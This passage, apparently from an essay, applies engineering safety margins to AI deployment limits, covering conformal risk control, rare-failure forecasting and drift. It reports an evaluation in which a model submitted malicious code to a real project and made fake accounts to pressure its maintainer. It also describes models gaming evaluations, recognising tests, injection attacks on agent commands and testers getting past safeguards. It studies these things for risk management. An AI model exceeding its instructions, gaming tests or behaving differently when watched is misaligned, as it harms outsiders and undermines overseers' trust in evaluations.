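| One limit for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

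Separate limits stopped the attacks but also most of the useful work. When the software replaced suspicious values with trusted ones instead of rejecting the whole command, the agents completed 25.2% of the tasks. Live agents might do better or worse, since they could change their plans after a command was blocked.

Each role also needs enough data of its own. The researchers had 145 to 531 target fields per model, which puts the floor of 1/(n + 1) below 1%. No calibration set had more than 22 credential fields, so the researchers had to pool credentials with other dangerous roles, and the resulting guarantee doesn't cover credentials separately. The six models together had only about 91 credential fields. By the 3/n rule, 91 fields could support a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence, while a limit of 1% would take about 300 fields.

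A low average can also mean that attacks are rare. In these tests, attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the commands' target fields, but the share is probably far lower in ordinary use. If attackers tamper with 1 target in 200, a system that stops none of them has a violation rate of 0.5% and meets a limit of 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe how to calibrate on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are. This seems the better choice for a safety limit, although the developer then needs realistic attacks to calibrate on.

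### Total risk and risk per case

Conformal risk control, as described so far, limits the loss over all cases, including those the system declines to handle. This can make a system look more reliable than it is for people who use its answers. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) used it to decide when a language model should withhold its answer to a mathematics problem. On one difficult set of problems, calibration reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, within the target of 6.5%. But the model answered only about 17% of the problems correctly after calibration, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

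Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a choice of two guarantees for selective deployment, where a system handles only the cases that look safe enough. The first guarantees that, over m new cases, the expected total loss from those the system handles is at most α × m. For this guarantee, their method makes the same decisions as conformal risk control. The second limits the average loss per case the system handles.

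The account-managing agent shows the difference. At a threshold of 50, the corrected loss is 1% of all actions, but only 79% of actions go ahead, so it is about 1.3% of those. If the company wants at most 1% of unreviewed actions to be harmful, it has to move to a stricter threshold. At 40, the figure is 0.5% divided by 0.70, or 0.7%. (The actual procedure is more complicated, because it has to allow for chance variation in how many new cases the system handles.)

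Bai and Jin recommend the total when there is a fixed budget for harm, and the average per case when only low-risk cases should go ahead. A hospital with a fixed capacity for correcting mistakes might prefer the total. A doctor reading a single AI-written report needs the average, because the reports the system withheld don't help in judging that one.

They tested both guarantees on drug candidates, predictions of how long patients stay in intensive care, and AI-written reports on chest X-rays. Average losses stayed close to the targets, even for the X-ray reports, which had only 100 labelled cases for calibration. In simulations, older methods that rely on general statistical inequalities also met the targets but approved far fewer cases. In theory, the best policy under a limit on total risk is to approve cases in order of expected risk divided by expected benefit, lowest first, although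 this ordering made little difference in the real data.

### Forecasting behaviour that testers haven't seen

These methods provide little information about failures that occur once in a million uses. Some researchers have tried to estimate how often such failures occur from how close a model comes to failing.

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always look safe in a single test, but the probability still measures how risky the query is.

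As people send more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. Suppose it is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The exponent would then be 2.7 among 10,000 queries and 1.8 among 100,000, where the worst query would succeed about 1 time in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the pattern, but it is still an assumption about the tail.

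The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the data.

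The average error over the wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors must have been on tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. The main tests also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute to calculate than the chance of any useful instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, or queries that differ from those in the test set.

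A later method measures the individual probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of that size from 500 samples. Without it, 500 samples with no harmful answers would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

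Their results also show that testing one answer per query can be misleading. The model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when the researchers took its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries.

Rewording a query can greatly change the risk. When the model Phi-4 was asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts must have included rewordings of nearly every original question, which made the test easier than predicting risk in real deployment. The method also requires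 access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as 1 in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to make the event more common. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over the events. The researchers chose events simple enough to check, such as whether a particular word fragment appears, but nobody has a comparable check for an agent that deletes a company's database.

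The best estimator also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models. Their own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer who wants a conservative operating limit has reason to prefer the older method, unless it raises so many false alarms that people ignore it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

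### Harms that suit these limits

Conformal methods work well for harms that are common enough to count and limited in size. Suppose a mistaken refund costs a company at most $500, and the company will accept an average loss of $1 per refund. Given the floor of B/(n + 1), the company needs at least 499 labelled refunds. For a catastrophe that costs $1 billion, the figure in California's law, the same average would require a billion labelled cases, even if none of them caused a loss.

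Someone also has to be able to recognise the harm. A reviewer can usually tell within days whether a refund was wrong, but may never learn whether an answer about chemistry helped someone build a weapon. If an AI judge supplies the labels instead, the guarantee covers only what the judge labels as harmful.

These methods are therefore suited to setting limits on what a deployed agent may do without review, or on which answers a medical system may give without a doctor. They could also replace part of the guesswork in the earlier margin with a measured bound on how often a monitor misses ordinary harmful actions. A developer can't use them to decide whether to publish a model's weights, because it has no large set of comparable past releases with known outcomes.

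When harms are rare and severe, a forecast from the tail that a dangerous behaviour will appear within the expected number of queries is a good reason to tighten a limit, even if the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. A forecast that it will not appear is a weaker reason to loosen the limit, because the worst errors so far have been much larger than a factor of ten.

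## What happens to a limit when conditions drift after calibration?

The 210 kN beam from the earlier sections meets its target because its load averages 100 kN. If the average load later rises to 120 kN, with a standard deviation still 20% of the average, the gap between strength and load averages 90 kN, with a standard deviation of 32 kN. β then falls from 3.8 to about 2.8, and the beam fails about once in 420 cases instead of once in 14,000, roughly thirty times as often. A 10% rise in load would make failure about seven times as likely.

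The original calculation was correct. To meet the target again, the owner needs to either use a beam with an average strength of 252 kN or bring the load back down to 100 kN.

### Loads that no longer follow the records

Wind, snow and temperature loads are drifting in this way because the climate is changing. Codes take their characteristic values for these loads from maps based on past measurements. *Implication of climate changes on design of structures* reports that most climate data behind the current Eurocodes are about 20 years old, and that the codes still lack models for some extreme loads, such as the winds in local storms. According to JRC, the European maps for temperature loads do not account for climate change, and a case study of Italy projects that both the highest and the lowest design temperatures will rise throughout the country.

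One way to correct mapped loads is to multiply them by a factor of change. Researchers run a climate model for a past period and a future one, then divide the future extreme load by the past one. If the model gives a snow load of 2.0 kN per square metre for the past and 2.4 for the future, the factor is 1.2, and a mapped load of 1.5 becomes 1.8. The ratio is still right even if the model overestimates both loads, as long as it does so by the same factor.

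This changes the characteristic value but not the partial factor. The partial factor allows for scatter around the mapped load, so it offers little protection if the whole map is out of date. JRC says the second generation of Eurocodes will take climate change into account, and its *Climate change adaptation* (2025) announces a technical report, by Polo Lopez and Tsionis among others, that covers methods for drawing the new maps. Each country then has to adopt revised maps in its own annex to the code.

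### Reassessing a structure that already stands

New maps help with new buildings, but engineers have to find out whether existing ones are still safe enough. In *New or Existing, Does It Matter?*, Tanner, Hingorani and Lara (2022) give two reasons to reassess a structure: its purpose has changed, or its properties or surroundings differ from what the designer assumed.

The engineer can now measure the beam's strength, which the designer could only predict. Suppose an inspector measures the strength of the 210 kN beam with a standard error of 10.5 kN and gets 210 kN. Combining this with the original estimate reduces the standard deviation of the strength from 21 kN to 9.4 kN. Under the higher load, the calculated failure probability drops from 1 in 420 to about 1 in 4,200, even though the beam itself is unchanged. If the inspector had measured 180 kN instead, the failure probability would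 have risen to about 1 in 190.

A proof load gives a different kind of evidence. If the beam holds a load of 180 kN, engineers can rule out any lower strength, and the failure probability under the higher load falls to about 1 in 1,800. However, about 1 beam in 13 would break during the test. Tanner and colleagues warn engineers to distinguish what a proof load shows about the tested structure from what it shows about similar ones, since a second beam from the same factory could still have a strength of 170 kN.

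Engineers assess an existing structure in stages, starting with cheap information and collecting better data only if the result is still unclear. A new part of the *Eurocode*, from the European standards committee CEN, sets out this procedure. If the structure does not meet the requirements, the owner can strengthen it or restrict its use, for example by limiting how many people may stand on a floor.

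Tanner and colleagues recommend judging a structure that is getting weaker by its reliability in a single year, calculated for the last year of intended use, when it will be weakest. A structure can therefore meet the requirement today and still need work before its planned life is over.

Codes often accept a lower target for existing structures. A European technical specification, quoted in *Modification of Partial Safety Factors for a Semi-Probabilistic Evaluation* (Loebjinski, Li and colleagues, 2022), justifies this by the higher cost of making a finished building safer. For old timber under variable loads, Loebjinski and colleagues propose a strength factor of 1.20 instead of the 1.3 for new timber, which lets engineers count on about 8% more strength.

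A lower target for deployed AI models would reward companies for releasing early and assessing later. A developer could make the same argument for one, since withdrawing a model that millions of people use is more disruptive than not releasing it, but the developer created that problem by releasing the model. Restricting access to a model is also much easier than strengthening a building with people in it.

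### When the hazard grows after the assessment

A model's hazard can rise even if its weights stay the same. Users may connect it to better tools, or token prices may fall until users can afford much longer runs, which AISI found can greatly raise success rates. A company may give the model access to more systems than the testers expected.

In the worked example, which used a margin of about 100, a tenfold rise in hazard after calibration increases the developer's chance of exceeding the tolerable level of harm from 1% to about 17%. A factor of 2 in that margin corrects a known bias, which leaves a factor of about 50 for uncertainty. On the log₁₀ scale, that is 1.71, or 2.33 standard deviations of 0.735, which corresponds to the 1% chance. The tenfold rise reduces the 1.71 by 1.0 to 0.71, or 0.97 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 17% chance.

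| Rise in hazard since the assessment | Chance that harm exceeds the tolerable level |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| Twofold | 3% |
| Tenfold | 17% |
| Fiftyfold | 49% |

The 20% rise that made the beam thirty times as likely to fail hardly matters for an AI limit, because the margin already allows for twofold or threefold errors. But the hazard from AI can also change by multiples. If ten times as many people get access, the number of potential attackers may rise tenfold in a day.

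### A buffer based on past progress

Some limits apply to a developer's whole series of models, and there the drift comes from progress in training. The pace of that progress can change quickly, as OpenAI's perplexity data show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

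Suppose in January 2026 a developer had set an alert 0.022 above the loss it considered dangerous, to get a year's warning. At the new pace, that buffer would have lasted about seven weeks. If the developer tested every six months, the loss could have fallen between tests by three and a half times the buffer.

The developer would probably not have noticed the break in time either. OpenAI's data cover 13 models in about four years, so there may be no new model to measure in any given seven weeks, and the developer would need several models to tell a new trend from a single good result.

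Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the apparent acceleration, and that OpenAI admits it measured the loss on a small amount of text. A more ordinary explanation, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast pace may not last. This explanation seems plausible, but it would not have helped the developer in the example, because a burst of delayed progress uses up a buffer just as a permanent change of pace does.

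Other measures differ on when progress sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note reporting that two capability indices show no break like the one in the loss. As a possible explanation, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, in three of four measures. The fourth came from a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A developer who watches a single indicator may therefore miss an acceleration that others would show.

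A buffer therefore has to allow for uncertainty about the pace as well as the expected pace. If there is a 10% chance that next year will be fast, the expected fall in loss is 0.9 × 0.022 + 0.1 × 0.156, or 0.035. A buffer of that size would last less than three months in a fast year. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of a full year's warning needs a buffer of 0.156.

### How far a shift can raise the risk

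Conformal risk control, which sets a threshold from labelled past cases, guarantees an average loss of at most α only if new cases resemble the old ones. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple bound covers every other situation:

risk under new conditions ≤ α + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. It ranges from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with no cases in common. If TV is 5%, we can pair old cases with new ones so that 95% of the pairs match exactly. Each remaining pair can raise the loss by at most 1, so the average loss rises by at most 5 percentage points.

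Suppose the account-managing agent from the previous section starts serving a new kind of client, and these clients account for 5% of its actions. The company had limited unreviewed harmful actions to 1%. If every action for the new clients is harmful and the monitor flags none of them, the rate rises to almost 6%.

The bound is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible change of a given size. For the beam, the rise in load from 100 to 120 kN is a total variation distance of 0.36, so the bound permits a failure probability of 36%, while the bell curves give 0.24%. The bound is almost useless when the target is very small. With a target of 1 in 14,000, it allows a shift of 1% to raise the risk to about 140 times the target.

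TV is also hard to measure. A company can see when the requests to its agent change, but TV also includes changes in the outcomes of those requests. If criminals start sending invoices that look exactly like the old ones, the company can detect the change only from the outcomes.

When the company knows how conditions are changing, it can do better by reweighting the old cases. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose invoices made up 90% of the agent's past actions and refunds 10%, and the company now expects an even split. Every past invoice gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and every past refund gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the rate of unreviewed harm at the current threshold is 0.5% for invoices and 4% for refunds, the average rate will rise from 0.85% to 2.25%, so the company can tighten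 the threshold before the mix changes.

Reweighting makes the data less informative because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, the 1,000 past actions have an effective sample size of 360.

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) state in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that reweighting past cases requires the weights to be known and anything that can happen under the new conditions to have been possible under the old ones. If the agent has never made a payment in cryptocurrency, the company has no past case to give more weight to and has to collect new data.

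*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) extends reweighting to losses that sometimes rise when the threshold gets stricter. The guarantee is weaker for such losses. Even without a shift, a company that chooses between 100 thresholds may exceed its target by up to 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, or up to 1.8 points with 10,000.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

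If nobody knows how conditions will change, a company can let the threshold respond to results. Adaptive conformal inference updates it after every action:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (α − loss)

η is a step size that the company chooses. The agent acts without review when an action's suspicion score is below the threshold, which starts at 50. With an α of 1% and an η of 5, each harmful action taken without review lowers the threshold by 4.95 points, and every other action raises it by 0.05. These changes balance out when 1 action in 100 is harmful and taken without review.

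Adding up all the updates over N actions gives

average loss = α + (first threshold − last threshold) / (ηN)

As long as the threshold stays on the scale from 0 to 100, it can fall by at most 50 points, so the average loss is at most 2% after 1,000 actions and 1.1% after 10,000, however conditions change. A larger step size η would bring the average closer to the target sooner, but with an η of 50, a single harmful action would send almost everything to human reviewers.

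The result applies only to the long-run average. A month of cautious operation after a bad week can bring the average back to 1%, which is acceptable when the errors are mistaken refunds but doesn't help if one of them was catastrophic.

### The experiments of June 2026

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on six open-weight language models. The models did tasks such as finding names in text or answering factual questions, and the system withheld any output whose confidence score was too low. When the test and calibration data came from the same source, none of the 80 setups approved by the most sensitive of three checks exceeded its target in the main run.

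Kotte then changed the conditions in three ways. In the first test, the system calibrated on the earlier part of a dataset and ran on the later part, as a stand-in for the passage of time. In the second, difficult examples became up to three times as common. In the third, the system calibrated on one dataset and ran on another.

| Change in conditions | Fixed threshold: targets missed | Adaptive threshold: targets missed |
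|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Difficult examples up to three times as common | rising from 8% to 56% | below 12% |
| A different dataset | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

In the last test, Kotte tried seven step sizes, and each missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases. The few runs that met the target withheld nearly everything.

A simple calculation shows why the new datasets were so hard. The target allowed at most 10% error among released outputs, but on the new data the models had average error rates of at least 40%. If 40 of 100 outputs are wrong, the system has to withhold at least 34 of them, and that is enough only if it picks out wrong ones every time. In general, if the overall error rate is μ and an output's loss is at most 1, the share it must withhold is at least

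(μ − α) / (1 − α)

At the highest error rate in these tests, 84%, the system has to withhold at least 82% of its outputs. No method of setting the threshold can avoid this, so the first check after conditions change is whether μ is still below α. This check requires only a labelled sample from the new conditions.

The adaptive formula in Kotte's paper lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which would release more outputs instead of fewer. This may be a misprint, but someone should repeat the adaptive tests before a developer relies on the results. The results for fixed thresholds don't depend on that formula, and they are more worrying for anyone who calibrates once and never checks again.

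### Prompt and truthful feedback

An adaptive threshold can respond only to reported harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and reviewers need 30 days to discover that an action was harmful. If the rate of unreviewed harm jumps from 1% to 5%, about 1,500 harmful actions will go ahead before the threshold starts to move, compared with the 300 that a 1% target allows. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, the rule will hold the recorded rate at 1% while the true rate is 2%.

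Which cases get feedback also matters. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the outputs it releases, and conditions can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee that the risk among released outputs stays below the target. The system has to release something to detect that conditions have become dangerous, and once it stops releasing, it gets no evidence that they have improved.

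A monitor that also received the outcomes of withheld outputs stayed within the target on all 16 transfers between datasets. On tasks where the target was achievable, it still released 65% to 97% of outputs.

The company with the account agent already has part of this feedback, because people review every action the monitor stops. It lacks reliable information about the actions that go ahead, which it could get by auditing a random sample of them. Waiting for customers to complain would miss any harm they don't notice.

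### Checking again and again

A company that expects drift will want to recalibrate often, but each recalibration is another chance to pick a threshold that is too loose. Hultberg and colleagues calculate that with 500 cases and a 10% target, the standard method has a 48% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds 10%, because its guarantee holds only on average.

Anytime-valid methods guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that every threshold in the whole series meets the target. They do this by demanding a larger gap between the observed rate and the target. The formulas in Hultberg and colleagues' paper give these limits for 500 cases, a target of 10% and, in the last two rows, 90% confidence:

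| Guarantee | Highest observed error rate allowed |
|---|---|
| On average over possible calibration sets | 9.8% |
| For this one threshold | 6.4% |
| For this threshold and all later ones | 5.4% |

With 5,000 cases, the last figure rises to 8.4%. The gap shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n, and Hultberg and colleagues prove that no valid correction of this kind can shrink faster.

Another anytime-valid method, which Kotte also uses, works like a series of bets that the harm rate is below the target, α. The company starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each case by 1 + 0.5 × (α − loss). With an α of 1%, each harmless case multiplies the score by 1.005, and each harmful one roughly halves it. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often the company checks it. The company can approve the threshold as soon as the score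 reaches 10, which takes 462 cases if all are harmless. A single check planned in advance would need 230.

These methods solve the problem of repeated checking, but they don't by themselves make old data valid for new conditions. Hultberg and colleagues' guarantee covers a shift only when the weights are known.

### Expiry dates, triggers and stages

An operating limit for an AI system should have an expiry date, which the developer can work out from the margin calculation. Suppose the developer starts with a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerable harm and will let it grow to 5% before reassessing. The hazard can then rise by (2.33 − 1.645) × 0.735 = 0.50 on the log₁₀ scale, a factor of about 3.2. The limit should therefore expire after six months if the hazard grows tenfold a year, or after about a year if it grows threefold.

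A stricter developer would calculate the risk for the last day before expiry, as is the practice for deteriorating structures. With tenfold annual growth, keeping the chance at 1% until the end of six months requires a margin of about 320 instead of 100. If the growth is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 a year on the log₁₀ scale, the margin is about 400.

When a limit expires without a new assessment, access could return to the previous, narrower stage. The developer then has a reason to finish the assessment on time, and users don't lose the system altogether. Reassessment may also show that the old limit was too strict, for example because defences have improved.

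An expiry date alone isn't enough, because the pace may change, as OpenAI's loss data suggest. The two reasons for reassessing a structure apply fairly directly to AI as triggers. A change of purpose would include new tools, more autonomy or a new group of users. A change in properties or surroundings would include a sharp fall in token prices, a jump in a capability index or an unusual share of unfamiliar requests. The limit would expire on its date or at the first trigger, whichever came sooner.

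More triggers mean more false alarms. If a developer watches five independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, at least one will go off in about 23% of quarters. That seems acceptable if an alarm leads first to a quick check of the error rate in the new conditions, and to a full assessment only if the result is bad. Structural engineers assess in stages for the same reason.

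Staged release lets a developer gather evidence from new conditions before relying on the agent in them. When the account agent gets a new kind of client, it can at first only propose actions, and people can review every proposal. The company then sees the outcomes for all proposals, not just the ones it would have released. After about 1,000 labelled actions, it can calibrate a threshold for these clients and let the agent act alone when the risk score is below it. A new version of the model should go through the same stage again, since the old version's record is evidence about a different model.

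Expiry dates and triggers don't work for a decision the developer can't reverse, such as making a model's weights public. They can't narrow access after release, so the margin has to cover all the growth in hazard for as long as people use the model. If the hazard grew threefold a year for three years, the margin would have to be about 2,800 on the day of release.

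## What if the danger is new, or reacts to the limit?

Recalibration helps when someone is measuring the thing that changes. It can't correct for a kind of failure that the calculation leaves out, and it works poorly when people respond to the limit or when a model detects that it is being tested.

### A bridge that was strong enough

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government. The first conclusion of their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, was that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in designing such bridges. The bridge failed because the wind made it oscillate.

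Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so a bridge that can bear the steady push, or static force, of a 100 mph wind has a safety factor of (100/40)², or 6.25, against the steady push of a 40 mph wind. But as the Tacoma deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow twisted it further. Suppose each twist takes five seconds and is 2% larger than the last. After 200 twists, or about 17 minutes, the twist is 52 times its original size. Doubling the twist that the deck can survive would delay the collapse by only 35 twists, or about three minutes.

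Physics textbooks often blame resonance, in which a force repeats at the rhythm of a structure's natural swing. Structure magazine objects that the wind at the site could not have supplied the regular rhythm that resonance requires. A self-reinforcing oscillation needs only a steady wind.

The limit state R − S has no term for this feedback, so larger partial factors on R and S don't address it. Engineers need a second limit state, such as the wind speed at which oscillations start to grow minus the actual wind speed. For the Tacoma bridge, oscillations started to grow at about 35 mph, and the wind on the day of the collapse was about 40 mph, so the difference was about −5 mph.

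State engineers had planned to stiffen the deck with trusses 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, relying on a newer theory in which the cables carried up to half of the static wind pressure. The change removed a reserve of stiffness that the bridge turned out to need, which is the loss of hidden safety described earlier. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state transport department (WSDOT), reports that the board named "excessive flexibility" as the principal cause of the collapse, and adds that engineers understood aerodynamic forces poorly.

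There were warnings. The deck moved visibly in the wind even during construction, and a university team completed its first wind-tunnel studies five days before the collapse.

### An AI failure with no attacker

An incident in July 2026 shows what the next unmodelled failure of an AI system might look like. To test how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems, AISI gave it internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The incident caused no real-world harm.

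The cyber models from earlier sections start from the number of human attackers. This incident had none, so those models would have predicted no harm, no matter how well experts had estimated the other factors.

After someone notices a new failure, ordinary statistics apply again. The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36% for its rate in that test. Researchers had long worried about this kind of failure, in which a model exceeds its instructions. Similarly, a rival bridge engineer had predicted the Tacoma failure in 1938. In both cases, though, the calculation people relied on left out the danger.

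### Misusers look for the weakest point

If a storm loads one of the 210 kN beams at random, the beam fails about once in 14,000 cases. Someone who could identify the weakest of 1,000 such beams and apply the same load to it would break it about once in 40 cases.

Safeguards on AI models face the second kind of load, the kind that reacts to the limit. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in 19 subject areas and 50% in a twentieth. If requests are spread evenly, about 3.5% get through. If misusers discover the weak area and all move there, 50% get through, about 14 times as many. In the worked example with a margin of 100, an increase of that size would raise the chance of exceeding the tolerable harm from 1% to about 23%.

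Safeguards are improving, but testers at the AI Security Institute could still get past those of every system they tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time the testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The extra effort probably deters casual misusers most, and it matters less once one person finds a gap and tells others.

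Developers can also respond to a limit by training towards the indicator it uses, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are equally dangerous, and measures the risk of each with an error of 0.3 on the log₁₀ scale. If it releases the version with the lowest measured risk, that measurement will be too low by 0.56 on average, a factor of 3.6. Testing the chosen version again would remove this bias, but it would not help much if training had taught the model to do well on that type of test without making it safer in use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on this problem, which people call "Goodharting" after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that measures become unreliable when people use them as targets.

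The tested models game indicators too. AISI uses a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but training towards a safety test makes it look less dangerous, so a developer can't assume that gaming will make an indicator overstate the risk.

### Thresholds that change the data

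Statisticians call a prediction "performative" if decisions based on it change the outcomes it predicts. When a bank announces what it looks for in borrowers, for example, applicants change how they present themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, extend the earlier methods for setting a threshold from labelled cases to this situation. Their procedure is:

1. Start with a threshold so strict that it allows no loss, such as sending every case to a person.
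2. Collect fresh cases while that threshold is in force.
3. Loosen it as far as possible while keeping

   observed loss + c + τ × (size of the step) ≤ α

4. Repeat until the steps become too small to matter.

The observed loss is the loss that the new threshold would have caused on the cases just collected. c allows for chance variation in the sample, and τ allows for how strongly people react to each unit of loosening.

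Suppose strictness runs from 1 to 0, the target α is 5%, c is 1% and τ is 0.5. If the first round shows no loss at any nearby threshold, the company can loosen the threshold by 0.08, since 1% + 0.5 × 0.08 = 5%. If the loss in the next round would be 2%, it can loosen by only 0.04. If the company thinks people might react ten times as strongly (τ = 5), the first step shrinks to 0.008.

Li and colleagues prove that, at a chosen confidence level, every threshold used along the way keeps the average loss within the target. The proof assumes a safe starting point and fresh, independent cases in each round. It also assumes, as in conformal risk control, that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The distribution of losses may shift by at most a fixed amount γ per unit of change in the threshold, and τ must be at least γ.

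In a test on credit data with simulated reactions, applicants could lower their predicted chance of default by 0.3 whenever that would win them automatic approval. With 2,000 applicants per round and a target loss of 30%, the method controlled the risk when τ was at least γ, which was no more than 1.38, and also for some smaller values of τ. Higher values of τ made the process safer but slower.

For AI misuse, the weak point is γ, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is usually unknown. They suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. But misusers may not react smoothly. If loosening a limit slightly makes a whole type of attack worthwhile, the loss jumps, and no value of τ is large enough to make a small step safe. The method also assumes that the data depend only on the threshold, but misusers can keep learning while the threshold stays the same. And a starting point with no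 loss may not exist, since even AISI's closed tests affected outsiders.

The procedure is still better than calibrating once with old data, because the developer takes small steps and may notice people adapting before taking the next one.

### Models that recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure also reported by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

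A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, or behave differently. But the statistical guarantees assume that test cases resemble cases in use, and a model that suspects a test in only one of those settings breaks that assumption. Suppose testers see no harmful action in 1,000 runs. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is then about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and its behaviour in them is no guide to its behaviour in use, only the other 40 runs count and the bound rises to about 7%.

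That is the most pessimistic reading. If the model suspects a test just as often when it works for real customers, the two settings may not differ much in this respect. Developers therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

There is little published evidence on dangers that react to the limit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of Anthropic's November documentation, notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for letting awareness of a test shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. For an older model, Mythos Preview, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security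 and Technology, cites about 29% of transcripts in which the model privately considered that it was being tested. That figure and cheema's measure different things in different tests, so comparing them doesn't give a trend.

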